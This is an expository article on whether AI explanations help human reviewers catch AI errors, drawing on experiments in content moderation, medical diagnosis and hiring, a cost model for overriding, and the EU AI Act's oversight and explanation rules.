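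The time people spend on a decision is also an unreliable sign of whether they checked it. In the student drop-out experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. Their final decisions were right 75.1% of the time when they took under two seconds and 66.8% when they took over twenty. People probably took longer on difficult cases. A platform that measured its moderators' diligence by the time they spent on each flag could end up rewarding hesitation.

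### Doubt in the wrong place

Some explanations make people look for a problem that doesn't help them judge the case in front of them. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga, Schoeffer and Kühl in which people read biographies and decided whether to override an AI's prediction of whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Some explanations highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", while others highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she".

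People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than other overrides, and the explanations didn't lead to fairer decisions.

Their suspicion was reasonable, but a crude method can still give the right answer. A woman whom the AI calls a teacher because of the word "she" may really be one, and a reader who reversed the prediction because of the highlight would then be wrong. To check, the reader has to look at the words about research or schools, which these highlights didn't mark.

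If an AI flags a hateful post and highlights the word "gay", a reviewer who suspects the AI of penalising any mention of gay people may dismiss the flag without reading the rest of the post.

An explanation can also cause the opposite problem, false reassurance, even when every statement in it is true. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students examine 80 chest X-rays each. The participants had training in reading X-rays but weren't radiologists. An AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a written explanation, with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, or with both.

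Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's finding was right. The two can differ, as when an explanation correctly describes a cloudy patch in the left lung but wrongly attributes it to pneumonia.

When the finding was wrong but the written explanation was comparatively accurate, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. They could confirm that the description matched the image, but that didn't show whether the diagnosis was right.

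Across all the images, participants were about equally accurate with all four displays. But when the AI's finding was wrong, those who saw only a written explanation were about 7 points less accurate than those who also saw a heat map. The map may have given people something to compare with the text. Participants still ranked the written explanations highest on average. They also thought the AI was less accurate with heat maps alone than with text, though its accuracy was the same.

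Kayser and colleagues found that heat maps, alone or with text, helped most when the explanations were good for right findings and poor for wrong ones. The drawn routes in the mazes worked for the same reason, since a wrong answer always came with a visibly faulty explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system would also help people, because it highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong. The quality of a language model's written explanation is a much weaker clue to whether its answer is right.

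Explanations don't always help people catch an AI's errors, even when they have the facts to check its decision. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants and an AI's score for each. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. People who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, although the researchers had expected explanations to direct people to the parts of a CV that contradicted those scores. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate.

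## When closer scrutiny is worth its cost

Reviewers who look harder for the AI's mistakes spend more time on each decision. They also reverse more decisions that were right, unless they get better at spotting mistakes. Whether the extra scrutiny is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from accepting a wrong decision compared with reversing a right one.

### A rule for overriding

Let overriding a right decision cost 1 and accepting a wrong one cost k. If the AI is wrong with probability p, accepting its decision has an expected cost of p × k, and overriding it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Overriding is therefore cheaper when

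p > 1/(1 + k)

The value k is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong AI decision than to override a right one. When the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1, and a reviewer should override only if the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. When k is 4, a chance of error above 20% is enough to override. For a post flagged as hate speech, k is how many times worse the platform considers hiding a harmless post than leaving hate speech up.

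In the earlier example of 100 flags, 20 of them wrong, Group A accepted 12 wrong flags and overrode 10 right ones. The more skeptical Group B accepted 8 wrong flags and overrode 21 right ones. If accepting a wrong flag does k times as much harm as overriding a right one, the total harm is 12k + 10 for Group A and 8k + 21 for Group B. Group B does better only if k is above 2.75.

| | Cost of mistakes | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
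|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every flag | 20k | 20 | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| Group A | 12k + 10 | 22 | 34 | 58 | 130 |
| Group B | 8k + 21 | 29 | 37 | 53 | 101 |
| Group C | 6k + 8 | 14 | 20 | 32 | 68 |
| Override every flag | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If Groups A and B were the only review groups available, the platform would lose least by accepting every flag unread when k is below 1.25. When k is above about 7.4, even Group B accepts too many wrong flags, and the platform would lose less by ignoring the AI. Group C, whose reviewers are better at telling right flags from wrong ones, does better than both other groups at every value of k.

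These calculations apply only to flags. When the AI leaves a post up, the harms are reversed, because accepting a wrong decision leaves hate speech up and overriding a right one hides a harmless post. With k at 4, a reviewer should override a flag if the chance that it is wrong is above 20%, but should override a decision to leave a post up only if that chance is above 80%. An explanation that made reviewers more skeptical of all the AI's decisions could improve their handling of flags but make them too quick to hide other posts.

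### What a check is worth

The table leaves out the reviewers' time. With k at 4, Group A's mistakes do 22 units less harm than accepting everything, so its reviews are worthwhile if the time each takes is valued at less than 0.22 units, or about a fifth of the harm of leaving up one hateful post. Group B's mistakes do 5 units less harm than Group A's, so any extra time its reviewers spend on each flag must be valued at less than 0.05 units. Getting Group A to perform like Group C would prevent 26 units of harm and justify about five times as much extra effort.

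The same reasoning applies to a single flag. Without checking, a reviewer would pick the option with the smaller expected loss, either p × k or 1 − p. A perfect check would eliminate that loss, so no check can be worth more. With k at 4, the limit is 0.08 when the AI has a 2% chance of being wrong, 0.8 when the chance is 20%, and 0.1 when it is 90%. Checking is worth most when the two options have similar expected losses. It is worth nothing if it can't change the decision, apart from what the platform might learn for later cases.

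### Conditions that favour doubt

The AI's error rate matters as much as the costs. Suppose Groups A and B each kept their rates of catching mistakes and reversing correct flags, but the AI was wrong only 5% of the time. Group B would then do better only if k were above 13. If the AI were wrong half the time, k would only need to be above 0.7. A platform that switches to a more accurate model should therefore expect its reviewers' old level of doubt to be too high, unless the cost of a missed mistake has also risen.

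Checking can also help estimate an unknown error rate. A close review of 200 randomly chosen flags would usually measure the rate to within about six percentage points, provided the reviewers can recognise mistakes when they look closely. The platform could then decide how skeptical its reviewers should be about thousands of later flags. That can justify checks that wouldn't be worth the reviewers' time for the individual posts alone.

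Irreversible harm also makes checking more valuable, but it doesn't always favour skepticism about flags. If half of the wrongly hidden posts were restored quickly after an appeal, with little harm done, a k of 4 would fall to about 2 and Group A would become the better choice. A hateful post that a reviewer restores by mistake can be removed again later, but its target may have read it by then. Skepticism about flags makes sense when wrongly hiding a post does the more lasting harm, for example when the post is a warning that people need to see today.

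Reviewers have a stronger reason to look closely when they know something the AI doesn't. A reviewer who knows that the two friends on the roller coaster have joked this way for years can judge an error to be much more likely than the AI's confidence score suggests. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, having a score that the AI lacked raised participants' accuracy by at least 15 points, even though the AI's reasoning led them to use that score less well.

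Disputed values are harder to fit into the rule, because people may disagree about k itself. Suppose the flag on the joke has a 15% chance of being wrong. A platform that sets k at 1 should accept the flag, while an author who thinks censorship is ten times as bad as a stray slur would want it overturned. Closer scrutiny can show that they agree on the facts and disagree about k, but it can't settle which k is right, so someone still has to choose. Scrutiny may also replace one AI's consistent answer with a different answer from every reviewer.

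Even under these conditions, closer scrutiny helps only if reviewers can tell right decisions from wrong ones. In the 100-flag example, reviewers who can't do this at all would do best to accept every flag when k is below 4 and override every flag when k is above 4. Reading the posts would take time without improving their decisions.

### When the AI is better than its reviewers

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right 90% of the time, supervised by doctors who are right 80% of the time. If the diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the doctor and the system will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, with the system right in 18 and the doctor in 8. A doctor who always insisted on their own view would lower the accuracy from 90% to 80%. Overriding the system helps only if the doctor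 can pick out the 8 cases, or if a missed error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a needless override.

People often fail at this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

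The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time, people alone were right 55% of the time when detecting fake hotel reviews and 81% when classifying bird photographs. With the AI, they reached 69% on the reviews, still below the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, above both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

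They found no significant effect of explanations on how well the combinations performed. But the experiments varied widely, so explanations could have helped in some and hurt in others, averaging out to zero. The AI systems tested are also old. The finding about relative skill matters more today than the overall average, because as AI improves, more tasks fall into the group where human involvement lowered accuracy.

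Accuracy, however, counts both kinds of mistake equally. Group B gets 71 flags right, compared with 80 for someone who accepts everything, but its mistakes do less total harm once k exceeds 1.75. A drop in accuracy is a good argument against human review only when the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad.

A newer study shows how little room people may have to improve on an AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions tested general knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. The AI answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, while the participants' majority answer was correct on 49.9%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even someone who always chose correctly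 between the two answers could have reached about 78%.

Experts might have caught more mistakes, though a stronger AI would make fewer of them on questions with agreed answers. In one of the deception tests, people were slightly more accurate than the AI because they noticed social manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more hopeful result. In a study of over 40,000 human and AI diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, groups that included both doctors and AI were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors that cancelled out. Combining several diagnoses is quite different from asking one tired reviewer to approve or reject a finished decision, and nobody has to find the flaw in the AI's argument.

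### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A platform can also let the AI's high-confidence decisions stand and send people only the rest. Suppose that, of the 100 flags, the AI has high confidence in 70, of which 5 are wrong, and low confidence in 30, of which 15 are wrong. If reviewers see only those 30 and are as good at judging them as they are at judging flags in general, the costs change as follows:

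| | All 100 flags reviewed | Only the 30 doubtful flags reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12k + 10 | 14k + 1.9 |
| Group B | 8k + 21 | 11k + 3.9 |

Selective review misses a few more of the AI's mistakes but reverses far fewer correct flags. Even without counting the time it saves, it is the better choice for Group A when k is below about 4.1 and for Group B when k is below about 5.7. Half of the flags in the selected queue are wrong, so Group B does better than Group A there at any k above 0.7, compared with 2.75 in the general queue. Reviewers who move from a general queue to a selected one should therefore be more willing to override the AI.

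These savings depend on two assumptions, and Xu and colleagues found problems with both. The first is that low confidence is a good sign of error. Their best method of using confidence to choose between the human's and the AI's answers reached 69.3% accuracy, only 0.4 points above the AI alone. That is a difference of about four questions, which could easily be due to chance. On the deception tests, the AI's confidence was no better than random guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

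Reviewers also have to be good at the cases they receive, but questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. On the questions where the AI's confidence was lowest, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people 28.4%. Always choosing whichever of the two was right would have given 53.3%, so these questions left more room for improvement than the full set. When people also saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose to 38.3%. About two thirds of that gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, on which people improved by about 17 points. On those it got wrong, they improved by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, however, unaided fact-checkers did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest.

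The roller-coaster flag might never reach a reviewer under such a system. Its confidence score is 81% because the text contains the slur, and the score doesn't reflect the friendship. A platform that reviews only doubtful flags would also need to review a random sample of the others to estimate how many mistakes like this it is missing.

### Explanations that help when the AI is right

Besides selecting which cases people review, a platform could vary which cases come with an explanation. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, tested what explanations do when the AI is right and when it is wrong. In the study, 257 medical students each diagnosed 15 real cases and were paid according to their accuracy. For each case, they divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The advice was right about 73% of the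 time. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw clinical reasons for it.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the correct diagnosis, no explanation | 87.4 | 14.3 |
| Points on the correct diagnosis, with explanation | 93.7 | 9.4 |

(These are the averages in the detailed results. The abstract gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6.)

Explanations helped overall, by about 3.3 points, because the advice was usually right. But they would have done more harm than good if a point lost to wrong advice mattered more than about 3.5 times as much as a point gained from right advice. For a less accurate AI, that ratio would be lower. If the effects stayed the same size and gains and losses mattered equally, explanations would do more harm than good once the AI's accuracy fell below about 44%. If losses mattered four times as much, the AI would have to be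 right about 76% of the time for explanations to help.

Wrong advice did the most damage to students whose first diagnosis was correct. They started with about 80 points on the correct diagnosis and ended with 35.7 when the advice had no explanation and 21.3 when it had one. Most of the drop came from the advice itself, and the explanation added to it. Students who started with a wrong diagnosis and got correct advice gained 13.8 points from the explanation. Giving the advice as a set of probabilities instead of a single diagnosis didn't remove the problem.

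Khanna and colleagues calculate that explaining only some of the advice, for instance when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, would be worth 25% to 40% more than always explaining it. Combined with selective review, this would give reviewers the doubtful flags without an argument for the AI's answer, though they could still get the earlier messages or the text of the rule. But the policy fails wherever confidence is a poor guide to error, because the AI's worst mistakes would then come with explanations supporting them.

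### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

There would still be some reasons for scrutiny even if an AI were right far more often than any reviewer. One is accountability. If a platform hides someone's post, a person there should be able to say why and answer for it, and a reviewer who confirmed the flag without reading it can't honestly do that. Another is that the person who wrote the post needs to know the reasons in order to object. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that people who can't see why a company decided against them can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions.

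People don't usually lose their claim to a reason because the decision was probably correct. It may therefore be better to treat that claim as a limit on what the platform can trade away for speed than as a fixed benefit of every check in the cost rule. The claim supports scrutiny rather than skepticism, since a reviewer can examine a flag, agree with it and explain why.

Human review can also give false comfort. In-Mind points out that people feel better about an AI decision when a person is involved, partly because they expect that person to explain it or to change it if they object. If the doctor supervising the diagnostic system isn't allowed to overrule it, or doesn't understand it either, patients trust it more for no good reason.

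### Oversight and explanation in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules on both human oversight and explanation for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

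Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for making the system's provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls, also cause it. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on an AI requires knowing the right decision, and for many decisions nobody can establish that.

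Awareness is a weak remedy. People still overrelied on the AI despite repeated warnings from Jain and colleagues. Even a warning that worked might only turn Group A into Group B, which would be better for some values of k and worse for others.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in it and of its main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the AI has to answer, but the article does not require a full account of the model's reasoning. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an opinion arguing that the article may have little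 practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with a similar right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Neither article has much practical force yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14, along with most other rules on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

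The amendment did not change the start date of Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter. Article 86 still has the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists as unchanged, so the right already exists formally. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk apply only from December 2027, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right's practical reach depends on that later date.

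Annex III doesn't list content moderation, so the reviewer and the person who wrote the roller-coaster post would have to look to the Digital Services Act instead.

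## Explanations for content moderators

Platforms usually handle flagged posts in stages. Calabrese and colleagues describe a system that scans posts for rule violations and immediately removes those it flags with high confidence. Trained human reviewers check the rest of its flags and any posts that users report. If an author appeals, reviewers decide whether the flag was a mistake. A platform that removed posts automatically at 95% confidence would send the roller-coaster joke, which scored 81%, to a reviewer.

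A post may be visible or hidden while it waits for a moderator to review it. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) describes both approaches at OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news sites. OpenWeb's AI either publishes a comment and flags it for a moderator to check, or holds it until a moderator approves it.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar division of labour. Language models decide the easy cases themselves. When a case depends on culture, values or unclear intent, they give human reviewers reasons or point them to the relevant rule.

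### Hard cases and short decisions

AI systems can misread sarcasm, as well as jokes between friends and reclaimed slurs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model wrongly labelled as toxic a sarcastic comment about "Lady" Hillary looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses".

Dialect and language also affect toxicity detection. *ToxCCIn* (2021) notes that early detection systems often treated slurs common in African American English as strong evidence of toxicity, although Black users meant no harm by them. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, cite research finding that Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, often gave the same content a higher score in German than in other languages. A platform can therefore be accurate overall and still hide one community's harmless posts far too often.

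These are good reasons to look closely, but moderators have little time. The moderators Calabrese and colleagues studied spent an average of 18 seconds on a post, a pace of almost 1,600 posts in eight hours without a break. Opening the thread and reading the two friends' earlier messages could easily take more than 18 seconds.

An explanation might save time because it directs the reviewer straight to the relevant words, or because the reviewer agrees with it and stops checking.

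### Faster decisions by professionals

Calabrese and colleagues tested explanations on 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts from a public research collection, 800 in each of three formats. Moderators saw only the post in the first format, the post and the rule it had supposedly broken in the second, and the post with coloured tags showing what was wrong with it in the third. For "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

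The tags cut the average time per post by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, enough to review about 125 more posts in eight hours. Showing the rule did not change moderators' speed. Most said they looked at it only when in doubt, while 60% said they used the tags consistently. Nine moderators became significantly faster with the tags, but three became slower. All three had started the experiment with the tags, so they may still have been getting used to unfamiliar posts.

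Accuracy didn't change significantly in either format, which suggests that the moderators hadn't started agreeing with the explanations regardless of whether they were right. The best test was the tenth of posts that broke no rule but came with an explanation saying they did. If the tags had made moderators more compliant, they should have wrongly condemned more of these posts. (Another tenth were hateful posts with wrong explanations, but moderators who believed those would still have reached the right verdict.) The experiment is therefore good evidence that moderators worked faster, but it doesn't show that they checked more carefully.

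Human annotators produced the explanations because the best available model for generating such tags scored only 53% on a standard accuracy measure. Calabrese and colleagues made the explanations wrong on a fifth of posts to imitate a model's errors, and some moderators complained about the mistakes. The researchers also point out that measuring moderators' accuracy against crowd workers' labels, as they did, is a problem because platforms treat their moderators' decisions as the standard.

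### Rationales about implied prejudice

Prejudice is harder to tag when no single phrase expresses it. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that name the group a post targets and state what the post implies about that group. They asked 454 crowd workers to act as moderators and choose one of four actions, ranging from allowing to blocking, for each of 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless.

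Some participants saw rationales by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long surpassed. Others saw rationales that the researchers had written.

| Correct action chosen | No rationale | GPT-3.5 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic posts | 44.1% | 46.5% | 51.3% |
| Harmless posts that looked toxic | 56.0% | 53.9% | 63.7% |
| Easy posts | 85.4% | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| All posts | 61.8% | 61.8% | 66.5% |

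GPT-3.5's rationales raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 2.4 points but lowered it by 2.1 points on harmless ones. If those small changes aren't due to chance, the rationales seem to have made people more suspicious of posts rather than better at judging them. The expert rationales improved accuracy on both kinds of hard post, by 7.2 and 7.7 points.

But the expert rationales were always right, so participants could have improved by thinking harder or by agreeing more. They didn't agree every time. When Zhang and colleagues counted only whether people judged a post toxic or harmless, participants with expert rationales were right about 64.1% of the subtly toxic posts, while anyone who followed every rationale would have been right about all of them.

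One post described Alabama as a place "where eharmony and ancestry are the same website". Eharmony is a dating site and Ancestry is for tracing relatives, so the joke accuses Alabamians of marrying their relatives. GPT-3.5's rationale left this out and described the post as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Of the people who read this rationale, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no rationale and 60% of those who read an expert's.

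Rationales also slowed people down, from a median of 10.6 seconds per post to about 15. People who saw only the name of the targeted group, which was one or two words, also took about four seconds longer. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of extra thinking, since the words take almost no time to read. If so, the extra thinking did little to improve accuracy, which was 61.7% overall for these participants, about the same as with no help.

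A better model should produce fewer misleading rationales. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-4 was right about 80% of the subtly toxic posts, while GPT-3.5's rationales were right about 60%.

### Arguments for one side or both

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, another experiment from 2023, tested how much opposing arguments would change people's judgments of the same posts. Researchers had GPT-3 argue both that each of 100 tweets was hateful and that it wasn't. Across several rounds, 2,400 people rated tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), with or without these arguments.

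Tweets that annotators had labelled as not hateful had an average rating of 3.16 without an explanation. The average rose to 3.64 when people read an argument that the tweet was hateful and fell to 2.73 when they read the opposite argument. When they read both arguments side by side, it was 3.14. This is clear evidence that people agreed with the explanations, since the tweets were the same and the ratings moved towards whichever side GPT-3 had argued.

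The study also reports that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets, but this figure is less convincing. It comes from comparing the majority view of three people who saw an explanation with that of three who didn't. Two groups of three will sometimes disagree about a borderline tweet anyway, and the original annotators were split on half of these tweets. The group without explanations was also not necessarily right.

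Presenting both sides gives people more to read. The longest pairs of arguments averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with them didn't scroll to the end.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI help for users, whose reports feed the moderators' queue. In the experiment, 450 people in Germany reviewed a feed that contained two illegal posts and chose the law that each one broke. One group had no AI help. For another, the AI suggested one law and gave a short rationale. A third group saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected.

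In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, the version with several laws still gave the strongest arguments for the wrong law.

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right law when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right law when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

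If the arguments had only made people more doubtful, people should have done much worse when the AI was right. They did less than five points worse in those cases, which could be due to chance, and 28 points better when the AI was wrong. If both differences are real, a single suggestion would produce more correct reports than the arguments only if the AI were right more than about 86% of the time.

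The AI misled participants most when it suggested a law closely related to the right one. They found it easier to reject a suggestion unrelated to the post. Moderators know their rules better than these participants knew German criminal law, so they might gain less from seeing the alternatives. The arguments helped participants choose the right law but didn't help them justify their choice. Independent raters found the reasons in participants' reports about equally good in all three groups.

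### Highlighted words and distress

Moderators also have to read abuse all day, sometimes about people like themselves. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 crowd workers, about half of them Asian, to check 12 tweets that an AI had flagged as hateful. The tweets came from a collection about COVID-19 and anti-Asian hate, and half of the flags were wrong. Some participants saw the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted, while others saw a counterfactual, a slightly altered tweet that the AI would not have flagged.

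Participants rated six negative feelings before and after the task, for a total score between 6 and 30. The total rose by 3.4 points among people who saw no explanation but by only 1.7 among those who saw highlights. With counterfactuals, it rose by 4.1 points for Asian participants and 1.7 for the others. Nguyen and colleagues tested many differences, so some of these may be due to chance.

Asian participants also worked faster with counterfactuals, taking 257 seconds for the 12 tweets while the others took 349. Nguyen and colleagues worry that this gives platforms a financial motive to assign hateful posts to moderators from the group being attacked, who would also suffer most from reading them.

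They suggest that highlights reduced distress because people could look at a few words without taking in the whole message. Reading less closely would be welcome with an obviously hateful post, but not with one like the roller-coaster joke. *Beyond Accuracy* found that when a flag was wrong, the highlights sometimes fell on a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context.

Participants judged tweets more accurately with highlights than with counterfactuals. This may be partly because some counterfactuals were odd. One removed the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" from a tweet that still insulted Chinese people without it. The overall accuracy figures don't show whether highlights helped people reject wrong flags or accept right ones.

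### Pointing out what a first judgement missed

A language model can list what a decision overlooked instead of defending it. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this and tested its notes on 232 people, who judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic. Participants saw how annotators from one demographic group had rated each conversation, then predicted the majority view of a much more varied set of annotators.

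Participants were right 49.8% of the time when they saw only that first rating, and 60.9% of the time when they also saw notes on the cues it didn't reflect. With another model's prediction alone in place of the notes, they were right 48.2% of the time, although the prediction contained more useful information than the notes. The prediction should have helped too if people had only wanted a verdict to agree with, so the notes seem to have improved how people read the conversations. However, Guo and colleagues report only overall accuracy, and 60.9% is still low for a yes-or-no question.

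For the roller-coaster post, a note could list the friendly tone and the invitation to join a ride as details the flag didn't account for, though the note couldn't confirm the friendship.

Advice can also correct some of a reviewer's biases and reinforce others. Li and colleagues had 50 people judge real disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. People judging alone tended to favour the more powerful side in several kinds of dispute. Suggestions labelled as coming from an AI weakened most of these biases but strengthened or introduced a few. The researchers had prepared the suggestions from real moderators' judgements, so the experiment shows how people respond to good advice they attribute to an AI, but not whether an AI would give such advice.

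### Checking the rules instead of every post

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that people can't check an AI's decisions one by one when it makes a large number of them. When they had earlier let a version of their model report toxic comments on a Reddit forum without checks, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

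Under conditional delegation, people decide in advance where to trust the model. A moderator searches for a word, reads a sample of the comments that contain it, and checks how the model labelled them. If the labels are reliable, the moderator adds the word to a list. The model then acts only on comments that contain a listed word and that it labels toxic. The rest go to human review or another system.

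A moderator who searched for "sissy" might find that many of the flagged comments were jokes between friends and leave the word off the list. After those few minutes of work, the roller-coaster post and every similar post would go to a person.

Lai and colleagues had 240 crowd workers each write at least ten such rules. Half worked with Wikipedia comments like those used to train the model, and half with Reddit comments, which were not part of its training. The researchers measured precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic.

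*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* found that people's rules gave higher precision than the model alone on both Wikipedia and Reddit. On Wikipedia, the rules also beat a cruder method that reported every comment containing a listed word, but they didn't on Reddit, because the model was much less reliable there. Precision doesn't account for toxic comments that contain none of the listed words.

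Explanations helped participants find rules faster but didn't improve the rules. The explanation was a list of the words the model typically relied on, and participants gained speed mostly by reusing words from it. On Reddit, their sets of rules were less precise than those of participants who had seen only the model's labels. They had accepted the model's choice of important words, and in this system each bad choice affects every comment containing the word.

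### Whose answer counts as right

Researchers need a standard for the correct answer before they can say that an AI was wrong. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own guidelines for BiasX, while Guo and colleagues used a majority vote. Barnoy's study of comments on the news site AOL shows how much the choice of standard can matter.

Barnoy compared decisions on ten real comments, two each for violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and the exposure of private information. The site's AI would have published seven straight away, while the site's professional moderators approved five. In an OpenWeb survey, 863 registered users made 8,588 judgements of the same comments and chose to publish in 66% of them.

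The AI and the moderators disagreed on four comments. By the moderators' standard, the AI was therefore wrong four times. It was also wrong four times if the majority of users decides, but only one comment is on both lists. (Two of the users' four verdicts were nearly ties, and the AI's decision to publish was provisional, since a moderator would check the comment afterwards.)

In three of the four disagreements, the AI published a comment that moderators blocked and most users wanted to keep. If an explanation led reviewers to override the AI on those three, they would be correcting errors by the moderators' standard but making new ones by the users'. Barnoy doesn't treat either group as the final authority. Moderators answer for the platform's policy and its risks, which users don't have to consider. The users also saw each comment without its thread or the article it responded to.

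Users sometimes chose to publish comments they agreed were toxic. In 38% of decisions to publish, they said the comment wasn't toxic, but in another 35% they said it was toxic but not enough to justify removing it. About 8% cited free speech. Users who accepted that a comment was toxic could agree with a rationale that calls it insulting and still want it left up. Similarly, a reviewer might accept that "sissy" demeans gay men and still think the platform should leave the roller-coaster joke up.

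## Explanations for people whose posts are judged

The person who wrote the roller-coaster joke can't override the AI. After reading the platform's notice, they can judge the decision unfair, contest it, or change what they post, and they may do one without the others. One author might be outraged but never complain, because the joke isn't worth the time it takes to fill in the forms. Another might support the rule but contest how the platform applied it. A third might stop posting without complaining, and a platform that counts only complaints could mistake this for agreement.

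A platform and the public can therefore want different things from the same notice. The platform saves money if authors accept its decisions and keep posting within the rules. The public benefits from that too, but it also benefits when platforms reverse their mistakes, and platforms learn about many of those only when someone objects. A notice that calms every author would make objections less likely even from those whose posts broke no rule.

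### Authors who don't know what they did wrong

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. About 60% disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. In written answers, 37% said they didn't understand the reason. Reddit did not automatically notify users of removals at the time, and 42% of participants learned of theirs only from the survey invitation.

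About 40% said they had received an explanation. They were more likely than the others to consider the removal fair, and slightly more likely to say they would post in the community again. Explanations that told people something new were associated with higher fairness ratings. Whether people thought a human or a bot had sent the explanation made no clear difference.

Participants who had read the community's rules just before posting were less likely to find the removal fair. This may be because they had tried to follow the rules, and some complained that moderators had removed posts that complied. The researchers didn't check whether the removals were justified, so these participants may have been right. The survey also can't show that explanations improved people's opinions, because communities that explain their decisions may moderate better in other ways, or moderators may be more likely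 to explain clear-cut removals.

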